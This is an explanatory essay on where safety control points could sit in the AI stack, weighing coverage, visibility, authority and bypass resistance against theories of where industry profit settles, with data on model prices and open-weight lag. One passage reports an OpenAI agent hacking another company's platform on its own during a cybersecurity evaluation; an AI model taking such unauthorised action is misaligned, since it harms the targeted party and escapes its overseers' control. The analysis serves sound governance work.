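# Which layer of the AI stack will hold the control points for safety

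## What is the AI stack, and what makes a layer a control point?

The AI stack is the set of layers that together deliver an AI service to users. Chips do the arithmetic, cloud companies rent out the chips, and a model (the trained program that produces text, code or decisions) runs on them. Other software connects the model to files, accounts and tools, and an application shows users the result.

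Most work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, is done at or directed at the layer of the stack occupied by frontier labs. These are the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. They train their models to refuse dangerous requests, test them before release and monitor for abuse. Whether this layer is the best place for safety work depends on how much AI use passes through the labs and who else in the stack could intervene.

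### The layers

There is no standard list of layers in the AI stack. *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake* (Huang, 2026), by Nvidia's chief executive, lists energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), by two legal scholars, lists seven stages from chip makers to end users, with separate places for data suppliers and for platforms such as online marketplaces. Huang's list has nothing between models and applications, and much of the argument about control concerns that gap. The table below adds three layers there. The first is the harness, which runs the model as an agent, a system that takes a series of steps towards a goal.

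| Layer | What it supplies | Companies in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors that train and run models | Nvidia (design), TSMC (manufacture) |
| Cloud | Computing power for rent | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud |
| Model | The trained program itself | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Harness | Software that feeds the model context, calls tools and keeps state between steps | OpenAI (Codex), Anthropic (Claude Code) |
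| Memory layer | Stored history, documents, preferences and working state | Databricks, Snowflake |
| Platform layer | Accounts and permissions, and the choice of which models, tools and applications reach users | Microsoft, Apple |
| Application | A product for a particular job | Thomson Reuters (legal work), HireVue (job screening) |

At the model layer, some developers, including China's DeepSeek, publish their models' trained parameters. Anyone can download these open-weight models, run them on their own machines and alter them.

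A single company can operate in several layers of the stack. Google designs AI chips, rents out cloud computing, owns a vast store of data in YouTube, trains the Gemini models and sells a Gemini application. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) extracted relationships between AI organisations from more than 13,000 public documents, and some of these relationships are unexpected. OpenAI distributes its models through Google Cloud, which belongs to a direct competitor. ByteDance gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues against measuring choice by the number of models available, because several models can depend on the same cloud, chip supplier or distribution platform. For these reasons, Curl and Rozenshtein advise lawmakers to regulate a company according to its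 role in producing a harm, whatever else it does.

### A clinic's assistant

Suppose a small firm has built an assistant for medical clinics. It answers patients' messages, books appointments and prepares prescription renewals. A clinic finds it in a large platform company's app store, which takes a cut of the fee. (*Going Headless?* (2026) describes similar real arrangements, in which the Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud marketplaces charge fees on other companies' agents.) The platform stores the patient notes and provides the connection to the pharmacy's ordering system. The firm doesn't train any models. A routing service picks one for each message, perhaps a cheap open-weight model to move an appointment and a frontier lab's model for a question about drug interactions.

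A patient tells a clinic's AI assistant that her blood-pressure tablets have run out. The platform checks her account and what the clinic allows the assistant to do. The harness retrieves her medication list from memory and combines it with the firm's instructions in a request. The router selects a model, which runs in a data centre. The model returns a reply and a pharmacy order, which the harness either sends or holds for a doctor.

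Now suppose her doctor stopped that drug last month and nobody updated the list. The lab received a list that looked plausible and had no way to know it was out of date. The platform company had the list but didn't know what it meant. The small firm had decided whether renewals wait for a doctor, and the only person who knew about the change worked at the clinic.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes this scattering of knowledge as general. The developer of a model understands its limitations and known failure modes but not how people will use it. The firms that adapt the model are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they shape it for the setting where harm occurs. The organisation that uses it understands the work best but may never hear of failures found further up the chain. This matters for responsibility, which the paper says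 presumes both knowledge of a risk and the means to control it. The paper calls the firms in the middle "deployers", but the European Union's AI Act applies that term to the organisation that uses the system, here the clinic, and the Act's sense is more useful. The small firm is then a downstream developer, one that builds on somebody else's model.

### Four tests for a control point

The idea of a control point in governance comes from the early Internet. States trying to suppress illegal material first went after the people who published or received it, and later turned to the companies in between. *Internet Points of Control* (Zittrain, 2003) describes a Pennsylvania law that let the attorney general obtain a court order forcing Internet providers to block particular locations. *Control point analysis* (Clark, 2012) generalizes the reasoning. Laws and public spending affect the Internet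 only through the actors who shape it directly, so one has to ask who those actors are, what options they have, and how others can influence them.

Carried over to AI, a control point is a place in the stack where one party can see, change or stop what passes through, and which is hard to go around. That definition contains four tests:

- **Coverage:** how much of all use passes through this place?
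- **Visibility:** what can its holder see there? It might be a sale, a volume of computing, the text of a request or a patient's whole record.
- **Authority:** what can the holder change or stop, and how finely?
- **Resistance to bypass:** how hard is it to get the same result by another route?

Market concentration is relevant to the first and last of these. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured it at each layer with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and United States agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Use of frontier models scored about 1,150, equivalent to roughly nine equal-sized firms, and cloud scored 1,410. Scores were much higher further up the supply chain, at 4,174 for the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, 8,100 for advanced chip packaging and 10,000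 for the machines that print the most advanced chips.

The index shows how many companies would have to act for a safety measure to cover a layer. It does not show whether they could act usefully, and as Akimitsu acknowledges, firms in a concentrated market don't necessarily have much market power. A safety measure can still work in a layer with a low score, because a law can bind nine companies nearly as well as one. Copies of open-weight models are a harder problem, because a developer cannot control how a model is run once it has been downloaded.

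A control point's resistance to bypass also changes over time. *Infrastructural power*, a study of how states deal with points of control on the Internet, lists six strategies, including paying for new routes around a node and building smaller local nodes. Both take years, so a control point can look hard to bypass until the alternative opens.

Chips and applications show how much results can differ from one test to another. Curl and Rozenshtein put Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80 to 95 per cent and TSMC's share of advanced chip manufacture at about 90 per cent, while ASML, a Dutch company, supplies all the most advanced chip-printing machines. Coverage is therefore close to complete. Visibility is poor, because outsiders can count chips and spot the largest data centres from satellites, but nobody at Nvidia can tell when a processor is being used to renew a prescription. Authority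 is blunt for the same reason, since refusing to sell chips stops climate modelling as well as weapons work. Bypassing the chip makers is very hard today, but restrictions give everyone they cut off a reason to try. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that DeepSeek's efficient methods may be one unintended result.

The ratings are nearly reversed at the application layer. The small firm and the clinic can see the patient, the drug and the order, and they can require a doctor's signature only for this class of drug. But their rule covers one product in one clinic, and a patient who finds the assistant too cautious can open a general chatbot on the same phone.

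### What has to attach, and against which harm

A layer that does well on some criteria and poorly on others may still serve one purpose well. The stack must perform three functions, and each requires different properties in the layer that performs it.

Oversight means watching a system at work and intervening, so whoever does it needs to see what the system is doing and have the authority to intervene as it acts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people cannot approve every action of an agent that takes long chains of actions, so it proposes requiring human decisions at points chosen by how risky and reversible an action is. The clinic might require approval before any order for a new drug and let a doctor review routine renewals in a batch on Friday. Developers would build the mechanism that makes the agent pause, deployers would choose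 when it pauses, and whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that directs the agents, would keep oversight consistent along the chain of actions. For the clinic, either the small firm or the platform company could run that layer, depending on whose machines run the harness.

Evaluation means testing a system before and after release. A lab can test a model for dangerous abilities without knowing anything about clinics. A clinic doesn't need to know much about models to measure how often the finished assistant gets renewals wrong. But the error rate it measures is for one combination of model, harness and memory, and the router may change the model after the test.

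Liability, the duty to pay for harm, operates mostly after the harm has happened, although the prospect of paying also makes companies careful. It needs a defendant whom a court can identify and reach, and who has money. Under tort theory, liability should fall on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Curl and Rozenshtein apply this to a case of false medical information and find four candidates: the developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the application's maker could have added warnings, the platform could have filtered the content, and the user could have checked it. They expect reasonable people to disagree about which of the four is the least-cost avoider.

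The kind of harm matters as much as the function. People who deliberately misuse AI will switch to a model or application that lacks the safeguard, so resistance to bypass matters most in those cases. Curl and Rozenshtein see more value in using chips and cloud services as control points when offenders are abroad or anonymous and courts cannot reach them.

Failure in a particular setting is different, because nobody wants it. The clinic does not want to evade a check that would have caught the stale prescription, but it has no one who can see the problem in time. This favours putting control points in the layers close to use.

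The third kind is harmful action by the model itself, where an agent pursues a goal by means that no person chose. Reed and colleagues distinguish the goal, which the human sets, from the means, which the agent chooses. They cite press reports from July 2026 that an OpenAI agent had hacked another company's platform by itself. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, by the evaluation group METR (August 2026), examines the episode, which took place during a cybersecurity evaluation. No app store, clinic or downstream developer stood between those agents and their target, so coverage of this kind of harm has to include what labs do with their own models in-house.

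Detailed knowledge of viruses is useful for both vaccine research and weapons, and a model's developer often cannot tell from one request which purpose the user has.

### The claim in two steps

The case for moving safety work away from the labs has two steps. The first is that models become commodities, so alike that buyers choose between them on price, and customers stay with whoever keeps their memory, tools and accounts. The second is that safety measures at the labs therefore lose leverage. A measure's leverage is the harm it prevents across the whole market, after users have switched to whatever it does not cover.

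Business writers already assert the first step. The investor Tunguz (2026) says in *A Change in AI Strategy* that models have become commodities. Messer (2026), an entrepreneur advising company leaders, reports in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* that the share of enterprises running three or more families of models rose from 68 to 81 per cent. That figure is weaker support than it looks, because a company may keep several models for their differences, as a hospital does with antibiotics.

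Even if the first step holds, the second needs a further premise. Petrol is a commodity, but regulators still got the lead out of it at the refinery, because the rule covered the refiners and drivers had nowhere else to fill up. Interchangeable models weaken a lab's safeguard only if one of the substitutes lacks it, is capable enough to do the harm, and gets the traffic. A router makes the last condition easy to meet, because it can switch the clinic's requests from a guarded model to an unguarded one overnight to save a fraction of a cent, and the clinic might not notice.

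Confusion over the term "control point" also makes the second step look stronger than it is. In business writing, a control point is a source of profit. *Profiting from innovation when digital business ecosystems emerge* (Bohnsack, Rennings and colleagues, 2024), a study of digital farming, defines it as a feature that competitors must navigate and that weakens their bargaining power. Messer's "choke point" is likewise a place where one party decides what customers pay, what they can use and how fast they can move. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) similarly forecasts that agent software such as Codex and Claude Code will capture the most value because it will be the gateway for traffic.

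The party that earns the profit may not be the one that holds control in the safety sense. A memory company could keep its customers for years because switching is difficult, but encrypt their records so that its own staff can't read them and therefore can't notice a bad prescription. The doctor who signs the clinic's prescription renewals earns nothing from the AI industry but can stop any of them.

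## What decides which layer of an industry earns the profit and sets the rules?

A company can charge more than its costs only if customers have some reason not to buy from a cheaper rival. Theories of which layer earns the profit mostly try to explain where that reason comes from and why it moves between layers. They are based on studies of computers, medical scanners and cars, mostly done before 2010, so applying them to AI relies on analogy. Carmakers once spent several years acting on a mistaken analogy with computers.

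### Two suppliers and a switching cost

The simplest case is a model of price competition that Joseph Bertrand published in 1883. Two suppliers sell identical products. Each extra unit costs 1 to make (the marginal cost), either supplier could serve the whole market, and buyers see both prices. If one supplier charges 1.40, the other can charge 1.39 and take every customer. The first then drops to 1.38, and so on until both charge 1. A supplier that went lower would lose money on each sale, and one that went back up would lose every customer. Two firms are enough to eliminate the profit, so a layer with very few companies can still earn almost nothing.

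Now suppose that leaving a supplier costs the customer 0.5 in retraining and lost records. The rival can't sell below 1 without a loss, so switching costs the customer at least 1.5 in total. The incumbent can charge just under 1.5 and keep the customer, although its product is no better.

That holds for a single purchase. If the customer will buy twice, a rival can discount the first unit to 0.5, because once it has won the customer it can charge 1.5 for the second and earn 0.5. With the switching cost added, the customer's first purchase from the rival comes to 1, and the incumbent has to match that. The incumbent then earns nothing on the first sale and 0.5 on the second. If rivals look ahead and have the money to discount, the total stays at 0.5 however many purchases follow, so lock-in is worth one switching cost per customer rather than one per sale.

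That 0.5 goes to the company that holds what the customer would lose by leaving. If another company holds the customer's records, the seller can again charge only 1.

### From the whole product to its parts

Harvard Business School professor Clayton Christensen proposed an explanation of how an industry gets into Bertrand's situation and where the profit goes next. *The Innovator's Solution*, his 2003 book with Michael Raynor, calls it the law of conservation of attractive profits. Under this law, when profit disappears at one stage of a value chain, the chance to earn it with a proprietary product will usually appear at an adjacent stage. Stratechery's *Netflix and the Conservation of Attractive Profits* reprints the formal wording, and Asymco's *Ten years ago* transcribes a 2004 talk to an open-source software conference that gives the reasoning at length.

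Christensen's theory starts from the observation that companies improve their products faster than customers can make use of the improvements. While a product still falls short of what customers need, a company that designs all of it has the advantage, because standards for how parts fit together limit what engineers can try. Parts suppliers do badly in this period. By Christensen's figures, General Motors once had 55 per cent of the car market and 80 per cent of the industry's profit.

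Eventually the product becomes good enough for most buyers, who stop paying extra for better performance and start to care about getting exactly what they want, quickly. Modular products suit these buyers because a maker can change one part without redesigning the others. Specialists take over the separate parts. The computer maker Compaq, for example, could not outperform Dell by adding a faster chip or bigger disk, because the suppliers of those parts also sold to Dell. The assembled product becomes a commodity, and profit moves to the makers of whichever parts still limit performance, as it moved to Microsoft and Intel after IBM bought the main parts of its PC from other companies.

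Christensen added a companion idea, the conservation of modularity, which holds that where two parts meet, one has to adapt so that engineers can tune the other for performance. In desktop computers the processor was the weak point, so computer makers built around it. With the BlackBerry, an early handheld email device, the weak point was the device itself. It needed a processor with only the functions it used, so the processor's maker had to adapt.

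Applying the theory therefore requires knowing which part is not yet good enough, and people who accept the theory can disagree about that. Christensen told the 2004 audience that Red Hat, which sells a version of the free operating system Linux, created its value with software that kept the system from crashing. The publisher Tim O'Reilly thought the value came from assembling the system and keeping it up to date. Those are different layers, so an investor would have put money in different places depending on which view they accepted.

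### Design rules and bottlenecks

Christensen's account starts with buyers, while Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark's *Design Rules* (2000) starts with designers. It divides the decisions in a complex product into visible and hidden ones. The visible decisions, or design rules, cover what the parts are, how they connect and what tests each must pass, and everyone has to follow them. The hidden decisions concern only the inside of one module, and the team that makes it can change them without asking anybody.

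Dividing a product into modules lets a company keep the redesigns that work and discard the rest. Suppose a product has two parts, and a redesign of either is equally likely to raise the product's value by 1 or lower it by 1. If the parts depend on each other, the company must accept or reject both redesigns together. It gains 2 a quarter of the time and otherwise gains nothing, for an average of 0.5. If the parts are modules, the company can accept or reject each redesign separately. Each part then adds 0.5 on average, so the product gains 1. The advantage grows with the number of parts and the number of teams trying to improve them.

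Whoever writes the design rules decides what information passes from one module to the next. This is a form of power that doesn't require profit, since a standards committee can hold it. Modularity saves effort because teams don't have to know what happens inside other modules, but it also makes systems less safe because some failures are visible only to someone who does know. For example, the clinic's out-of-date medication list reached the model in the right format, but that format didn't record when anyone had last checked the list.

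In 2015 Baldwin distinguished two kinds of bottleneck. A technical bottleneck is a component whose poor performance limits the whole system. It becomes a strategic bottleneck when somebody has solved the problem and controls access to the solution. If no assistant can reliably send orders to pharmacies, the connection to pharmacies is a technical bottleneck for every clinic. If three firms then build good connections, the problem is gone and competition keeps their prices low. But if pharmacies accept only one firm's connection, that connection is a strategic bottleneck, and the firm can charge clinics nearly what the whole service is worth to them.

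Bohnsack and colleagues doubt that such positions last as long in digital industries, because customers can switch to a rival's solution more quickly. In smart farming, they found that bargaining power came from combining older assets, such as access to farmers, with newer ones, such as ownership of the customer's data.

### What the invention needs in order to sell

The first company to solve a technical problem can still lose the business. In 1973 the British company EMI introduced the CAT scanner, which builds cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays, to the United States. Within six years EMI had lost its market lead, and by the eighth year it had left the market. The economist David Teece's *Profiting From Technological Innovation* (1986) proposed what is now the standard explanation for such cases. A revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, opens with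 the example of EMI.

How much of the profit a pioneer keeps depends partly on how easily others can copy the invention. Coca-Cola can keep its formula secret, while the inventor of a mathematical method such as the simplex algorithm has almost no way to protect it. Early in an industry's life, firms compete with very different designs. Once one design wins, they compete on price, and success depends on what Teece calls complementary assets: the factories, sales channels, repair services and other products that an invention needs to reach its users. Some of these assets are generic. Ordinary equipment can make most of a running shoe, so the shoe's inventor can hire a factory on normal terms. Others are tied to the invention. Mazda's rotary engine needed specialised repair shops, and the shops needed the engine. If an invention is easy to copy and its complementary assets are scarce, the owners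 of those assets may take most of the profit.

Teece's discussion of petrochemicals describes a source of control as well as profit. A company that licenses a refining process often depends on the inventor for the catalyst, which it cannot reproduce by analysing a sample. If the company breaks the licence terms, the inventor can cut off the supply, and the plant may have to close. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can similarly cut off customers who break its terms. It gives up that control if it publishes the weights, because others can then run the model themselves.

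Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, lists AI among "enabling technologies", which keep improving and are built on by other industries. Their pioneers typically keep only a tiny fraction of the value, because so much spills over to others. With open-source machine learning, Teece expected the returns to depend on good data and a distinct product. He also expected machine learning to be most profitable inside particular firms, because he thought algorithms did better at narrow tasks. General-purpose models have since weakened that reasoning, but the point about data and products doesn't depend on it.

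An innovator who follows Teece will often try to own the scarce assets. *Benefiting from innovation* (Jacobides, Knudsen and Augier, 2006) describes a cheaper way, which is to make those assets less scarce. A firm that gets many suppliers to compete in the neighbouring layer can keep the profit in its own layer without buying any of them. The paper uses the term "industry architecture" for how a sector divides labour ("who does what") and profit ("who takes what"). Firms try to change who does what in order to change who takes what, and they can misjudge the result. In an example from Bohnsack and colleagues, a tractor maker that lets an outside company run the app store in its tractors may lose its say over which apps farmers can use.

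### Why the carmakers kept control

Christensen's 2004 talk applied the law to cars, which had become more than good enough. His family's Toyota Corolla, for example, had gone out of style about five years before it wore out. Large suppliers were delivering whole subsystems, and Dana, which made a complete rolling chassis, now determined how a Ford felt on the road. General Motors and Ford had turned their parts divisions into separate companies, Delphi and Visteon. Christensen thought they had sold the businesses that would earn the future profit and kept the assembly work that had earned it in the past.

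The profit stayed with the carmakers. In *Agency, Structure, and the Dominance of OEMs*, Jacobides, MacDuffie and Tae put the share of the sector's value held by carmakers, or original equipment manufacturers (OEMs), at 70 to 80 per cent or more between 1984 and 2004, with little change, while value in the computer industry shifted dramatically to specialised suppliers. By the time Christensen spoke, Fiat had dropped its modular strategy and Ford had closed its Modularity Task Force.

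The study draws on interviews that researchers in seven countries held with carmakers and suppliers, mostly between 1998 and 2003, as events unfolded. Carmakers had started the change themselves, modeling it on the PC industry. Staff at one of the big three American companies told a researcher that *Design Rules* and Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* were required reading. Baldwin later recalled worrying less about "the possibility that the framework just didn't fit" than about power passing to suppliers.

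It fitted badly. Purchasing managers feared depending on a supplier with poor quality, and product engineers distrusted the suppliers' designs so much that they duplicated the work. Suppliers wanted to develop standard parts that they could sell to several carmakers, but the carmakers refused. Suppliers also discovered that designing a whole module could make them responsible for certifying it with regulators, which they did not want.

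Jacobides and colleagues give several reasons why the carmakers could back out of the modular plan. The carmakers owned the component designs, the brands and the supply of replacement parts, and they controlled sales through franchised dealers. A new model took four to six years, which gave them time to reconsider. They also answered to regulators for the finished car and to the courts for its defects. That responsibility required engineers who understood how all the parts worked together, and the modular plan would have given that expertise away.

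Responsibility for the whole product can by itself create a control point. A company that must answer for a car has good reason to find out what is in it and to insist on the power to reject parts. Every component goes through that company, so a brake maker has no other way to get its brakes into the car. Much of this came from law. Regulators and courts had decided who would answer for a finished car, and carmakers developed their knowledge and authority as a result.

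It is harder to say how much responsibility mattered, because the study cannot separate its effect from those of dealers, brands and slow product cycles. Cars were also less modular than they looked. The "modules" were units that were convenient to assemble, with closed designs that differed from one carmaker to the next. Christensen could reply that the law's conditions had never been met. That would defend the law but make it less useful, since the car industry's own executives had misjudged those conditions. One Toyota executive, however, told the researchers in 1999 that modules would cause quality problems for competitors.

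A company that is responsible for a product also needs bargaining power over its suppliers. Bicycle brands are responsible for their bicycles too, yet Jacobides and colleagues cite Shimano, a component maker, as a firm that became a bottleneck. Liability would give the small company behind the clinic's assistant a motive to control its suppliers, but it might have to pay for a wrong prescription and still be unable to make a frontier lab change anything. Interchangeable models would help, because the company could then drop a lab that refused.

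Firms close to where a technology is used also benefit from knowing the setting. *Who profits from industry 4.0?* argues that factory owners can stop value from moving to outside data-analytics firms by using their better access to the context in which the data arises. It proposes giving shop-floor workers more power over how the factory uses the technology. The clinic is in a comparable position, since its staff knew that the drug had been stopped.

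### How the forecasts turned out

Christensen was wrong about Apple as well as cars. In January 2006 he predicted that Apple could not sustain the iPod's success, because standards would emerge and profit would move to the makers of its subsystems. In June 2007 he predicted that Apple would not succeed with the iPhone, and in 2012 he still worried that "modularity will do its work on Apple". The technology analyst Ben Thompson collected these forecasts in Stratechery's *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong* and traced the error to the cases the theory was based on, in which most buyers were businesses.

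A company ordering 500 PCs compares specifications and prices, and the person who signs the order may never use one. Consumers use what they buy, so they care about how pleasant and easy it is to use, which no specification sheet records. Thompson argues that a product can never be too pleasant or too easy to use. If he is right, a modular rival never becomes good enough, and the integrated company keeps its profit.

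Thompson's argument explains the iPhone well, but one of his own examples shows its limits. Buyers left the Macintosh in large numbers once Windows 95 was good enough. Even if a product's user experience can never be too good, a cheaper rival can come close enough to take most of the market. The distinction between types of buyer still holds, so profit from AI could settle in one layer where companies choose the product and in another where people choose for themselves.

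The law can also support opposite forecasts. In 2004 Christensen argued that the BlackBerry had to be an integrated product because the device itself wasn't good enough. In the same talk, he forecast that mobile phones would become modular and that a thousand Chinese assemblers would compete away the profit. Thompson credits the BlackBerry argument with predicting that Intel would lose the mobile chip market to ARM designs. Asymco's *Law of conservation of modularity* later extended the argument to smartphones and concluded that they needed an integrated design, which is roughly the argument for the iPhone.

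A broader check, MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, covered 77 examples from Christensen's books. It surveyed and interviewed at least one expert on each example, without mentioning the theory until the end. It tested four claims about the established firms: that they were steadily improving their products, that they overshot what customers needed, that they could have responded to the newcomer, and that they floundered. Only 7 of the 77 cases (9 per cent) fitted all four. Experts rejected the overshoot claim most often, in 60 cases (78 per cent). In 29 cases (38 per cent) the newcomer did not displace the established firms.

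These are opinions, often from one or two people per case. They are also about disruption, Christensen's theory of how newcomers with cheap products defeat established firms, and not directly about where profit goes in a value chain. But the law of conservation of attractive profits also depends on overshoot, because products must become more than good enough before interfaces standardise. If overshoot is rare even in examples that Christensen chose, the trigger for that sequence is in doubt.

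In *Disruptive Innovation*, Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) complain that empirical research has rarely engaged with the theory's main arguments. They present the theory's failures as anomalies that improved it, for instance by prompting a distinction between newcomers who enter at the bottom of an existing market and those who create a new one. Theories normally develop this way, but each added category helps the theory fit past cases without helping it predict new ones.

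Bertrand's and Teece's reasoning doesn't depend on products overshooting what customers need. If products are alike and switching is easy, their sellers will earn little, and the profit will go to whoever supplies something scarce that customers need alongside those products. We need evidence about AI to tell what that scarce thing will be.

### Profit and the cost of a safety check

In these theories, safety matters only to the extent that someone in the value chain pays for it. In Christensen's theory, the buyer judges whether a product is "good enough". One medical expert in the 77-case check, asked whether surgery had overshot its customers' needs, wondered whether that would mean "too little risk of death". Patients will always want safer operations, but a company buying software may care less about harm to people it never meets.

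A firm that sets the rules for others does not necessarily protect them. *Externalities and complementarities in platforms and ecosystems* (Jacobides, Cennamo and Gawer, 2023) describes failures that arise from the same arrangements that make platforms successful. The firm in charge can abuse its dominance to take a disproportionate share, which discourages others from taking part or supplying good quality. Members who pursue their own interests can also damage the system they all depend on.

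Suppose a safety check would raise two suppliers' cost per unit from 1 to 1.1, and buyers place no value on it. A supplier whose customers face a switching cost of 0.5 can pay for the check out of its margin without losing any of them. It would also keep them all if it skipped the check, so being able to pay for the check doesn't make the supplier likely to run it.

Without switching costs, a supplier that is the only one to adopt the check has to charge 1.1 and loses all its customers. If the law requires both suppliers to adopt it, both charge 1.1 and buyers pay it. Neither supplier earns a profit before or after the rule, but under the rule every unit sold has passed the check. As with the ban on lead in petrol, this lasts only until a third supplier outside the law's reach offers the same product unchecked for 1.

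## Are AI models becoming interchangeable?

In Bertrand's model, two suppliers are enough to push the price down to cost, but only if buyers regard their products as identical and either supplier could serve everybody. AI models meet those conditions only for some kinds of work. Most of the evidence comes from prices, benchmark scores (results on standard sets of test questions) and reports of business deals. Very little of it covers profit margins, which would be the most direct test.

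### The price of a fixed level of capability

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that this cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

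Broader price indices show a slower fall than Epoch AI's figures, probably because Epoch AI tracks only the cheapest model able to reach a given score, while the indices cover prices across the market. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* estimates that quality-adjusted prices for language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, or about 50 per cent a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found a fall of 52 per cent a year.

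Zhu also found that the prices of individual models fell by only about 10 per cent a year after release. Developers mostly release cheaper models that do the same work instead of cutting the prices of existing ones. A customer who never changes models therefore misses most of the fall in price, which is a good reason to build products that can switch models easily.

Falling prices don't prove that competition has removed the profit, because a monopolist whose costs fall will usually charge less too. Investor subsidies may also explain part of the decline. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors are covering large losses at AI companies.

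Buyers also care about the cost of finished work, but developers charge by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. Zhu found that the price per completed task had stopped falling. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price per token fell. The OECD expects agents to have a similar effect.

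The exact rate of decline is also uncertain. When Zhu excluded benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models barely changed, but the price index moved by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the fall it was measuring. Quality-adjusted prices are still falling after a correction of that size in either direction, but a forecast that depends on a particular rate is unreliable.

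### How easily customers can switch

Customers have many more models to choose from than they did three years ago. The OECD counted nine developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, while the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453. The OECD also tracks an "AI Economic Frontier", the highest performance available at each price, because most of those models are not the best buy at any price. The number of developers on that frontier rose from two to eight over three years, and a developer typically stays there for only a few months. The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic, meaning a few firms dominate it.

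Changing models can take very little technical work. The Chinese company Moonshot AI began selling access to its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 23 October 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) describes how the programmer Simon Willison tried the model that day with a tool that works with any service accepting requests in OpenAI's format. The tool needed an address, an access key and the model's name. In Baldwin and Clark's terms, OpenAI's request format has become a design rule that the company's competitors follow.

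Kimi was also a plausible substitute on quality. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 on its Intelligence Index, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Kimi cost half as much per token as Opus.

Routing services make switching even easier. OpenRouter gives customers one connection to models from many developers. Du (2026) collected its prices for 318 models in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*. Some companies send tasks to different models within their own products, depending on difficulty. Cen and colleagues' supply-chain database includes a report that IBM rents OpenAI's models when a client's application needs a larger one. According to Messer's figures, most enterprises also use several families of models, but they may rarely move the same job from one to another.

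Consumer use of AI models became more concentrated while the number of alternatives grew. The consultancy Fideres estimates that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini together accounted for around 85 per cent of consumer use in 2025 and 91 per cent in 2026. People may prefer these three because they are better, or may stay with them out of habit or because their history is stored there. The combined figure also does not show how much people switch among the three.

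### How far open-weight models are behind

An open-weight model is the most complete kind of substitute, because its developer can't withdraw it or raise its price once people have downloaded it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on a general index.

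On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

These figures change from week to week. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. Raschka's figures for earlier releases do not show a steady trend either. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. *How far behind is open-source AI?* charts the same gap and shows a peak near ten months around December 2024 and a range of about two to three and a half months by mid-2026.

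A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability when the leaders are improving quickly. In late October, Kimi was three points behind the top closed model on the Intelligence Index. By 4 December, it was 11 to 12 points behind the leaders, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

The measured lag of open models depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI calculates an average lag for 2026 from its general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate version of that index that covers only cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on narrow hacking tasks and on long exercises in simulated networks. *How far behind are open models?* compared nine benchmarks that have public questions with eight that have private ones.

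| Test | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Narrow cybersecurity tasks, mid-2026 | 4 months | AISI |
| Long cybersecurity exercises, mid-2026 | 7 months | AISI |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
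| Benchmarks with private questions | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The three-month figure is therefore at the low end. Open-weight models do worse on questions their developers could not have seen, which suggests that public benchmarks overstate their abilities. They also do worse in cybersecurity, where the lag matters most for misuse. But AISI's earlier internal tests found a cybersecurity lag of six to ten months, so the lag may be shrinking.

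### What only the newest models can do

The gap between models is easiest to miss on short tests. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and any error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes the job 37 per cent of the time, while one that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time finishes it 13 per cent of the time. Almost nobody would notice the difference between them on a single question. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the numbers are only an illustration, but they show why models that look alike in a chat window may not be interchangeable as agents.

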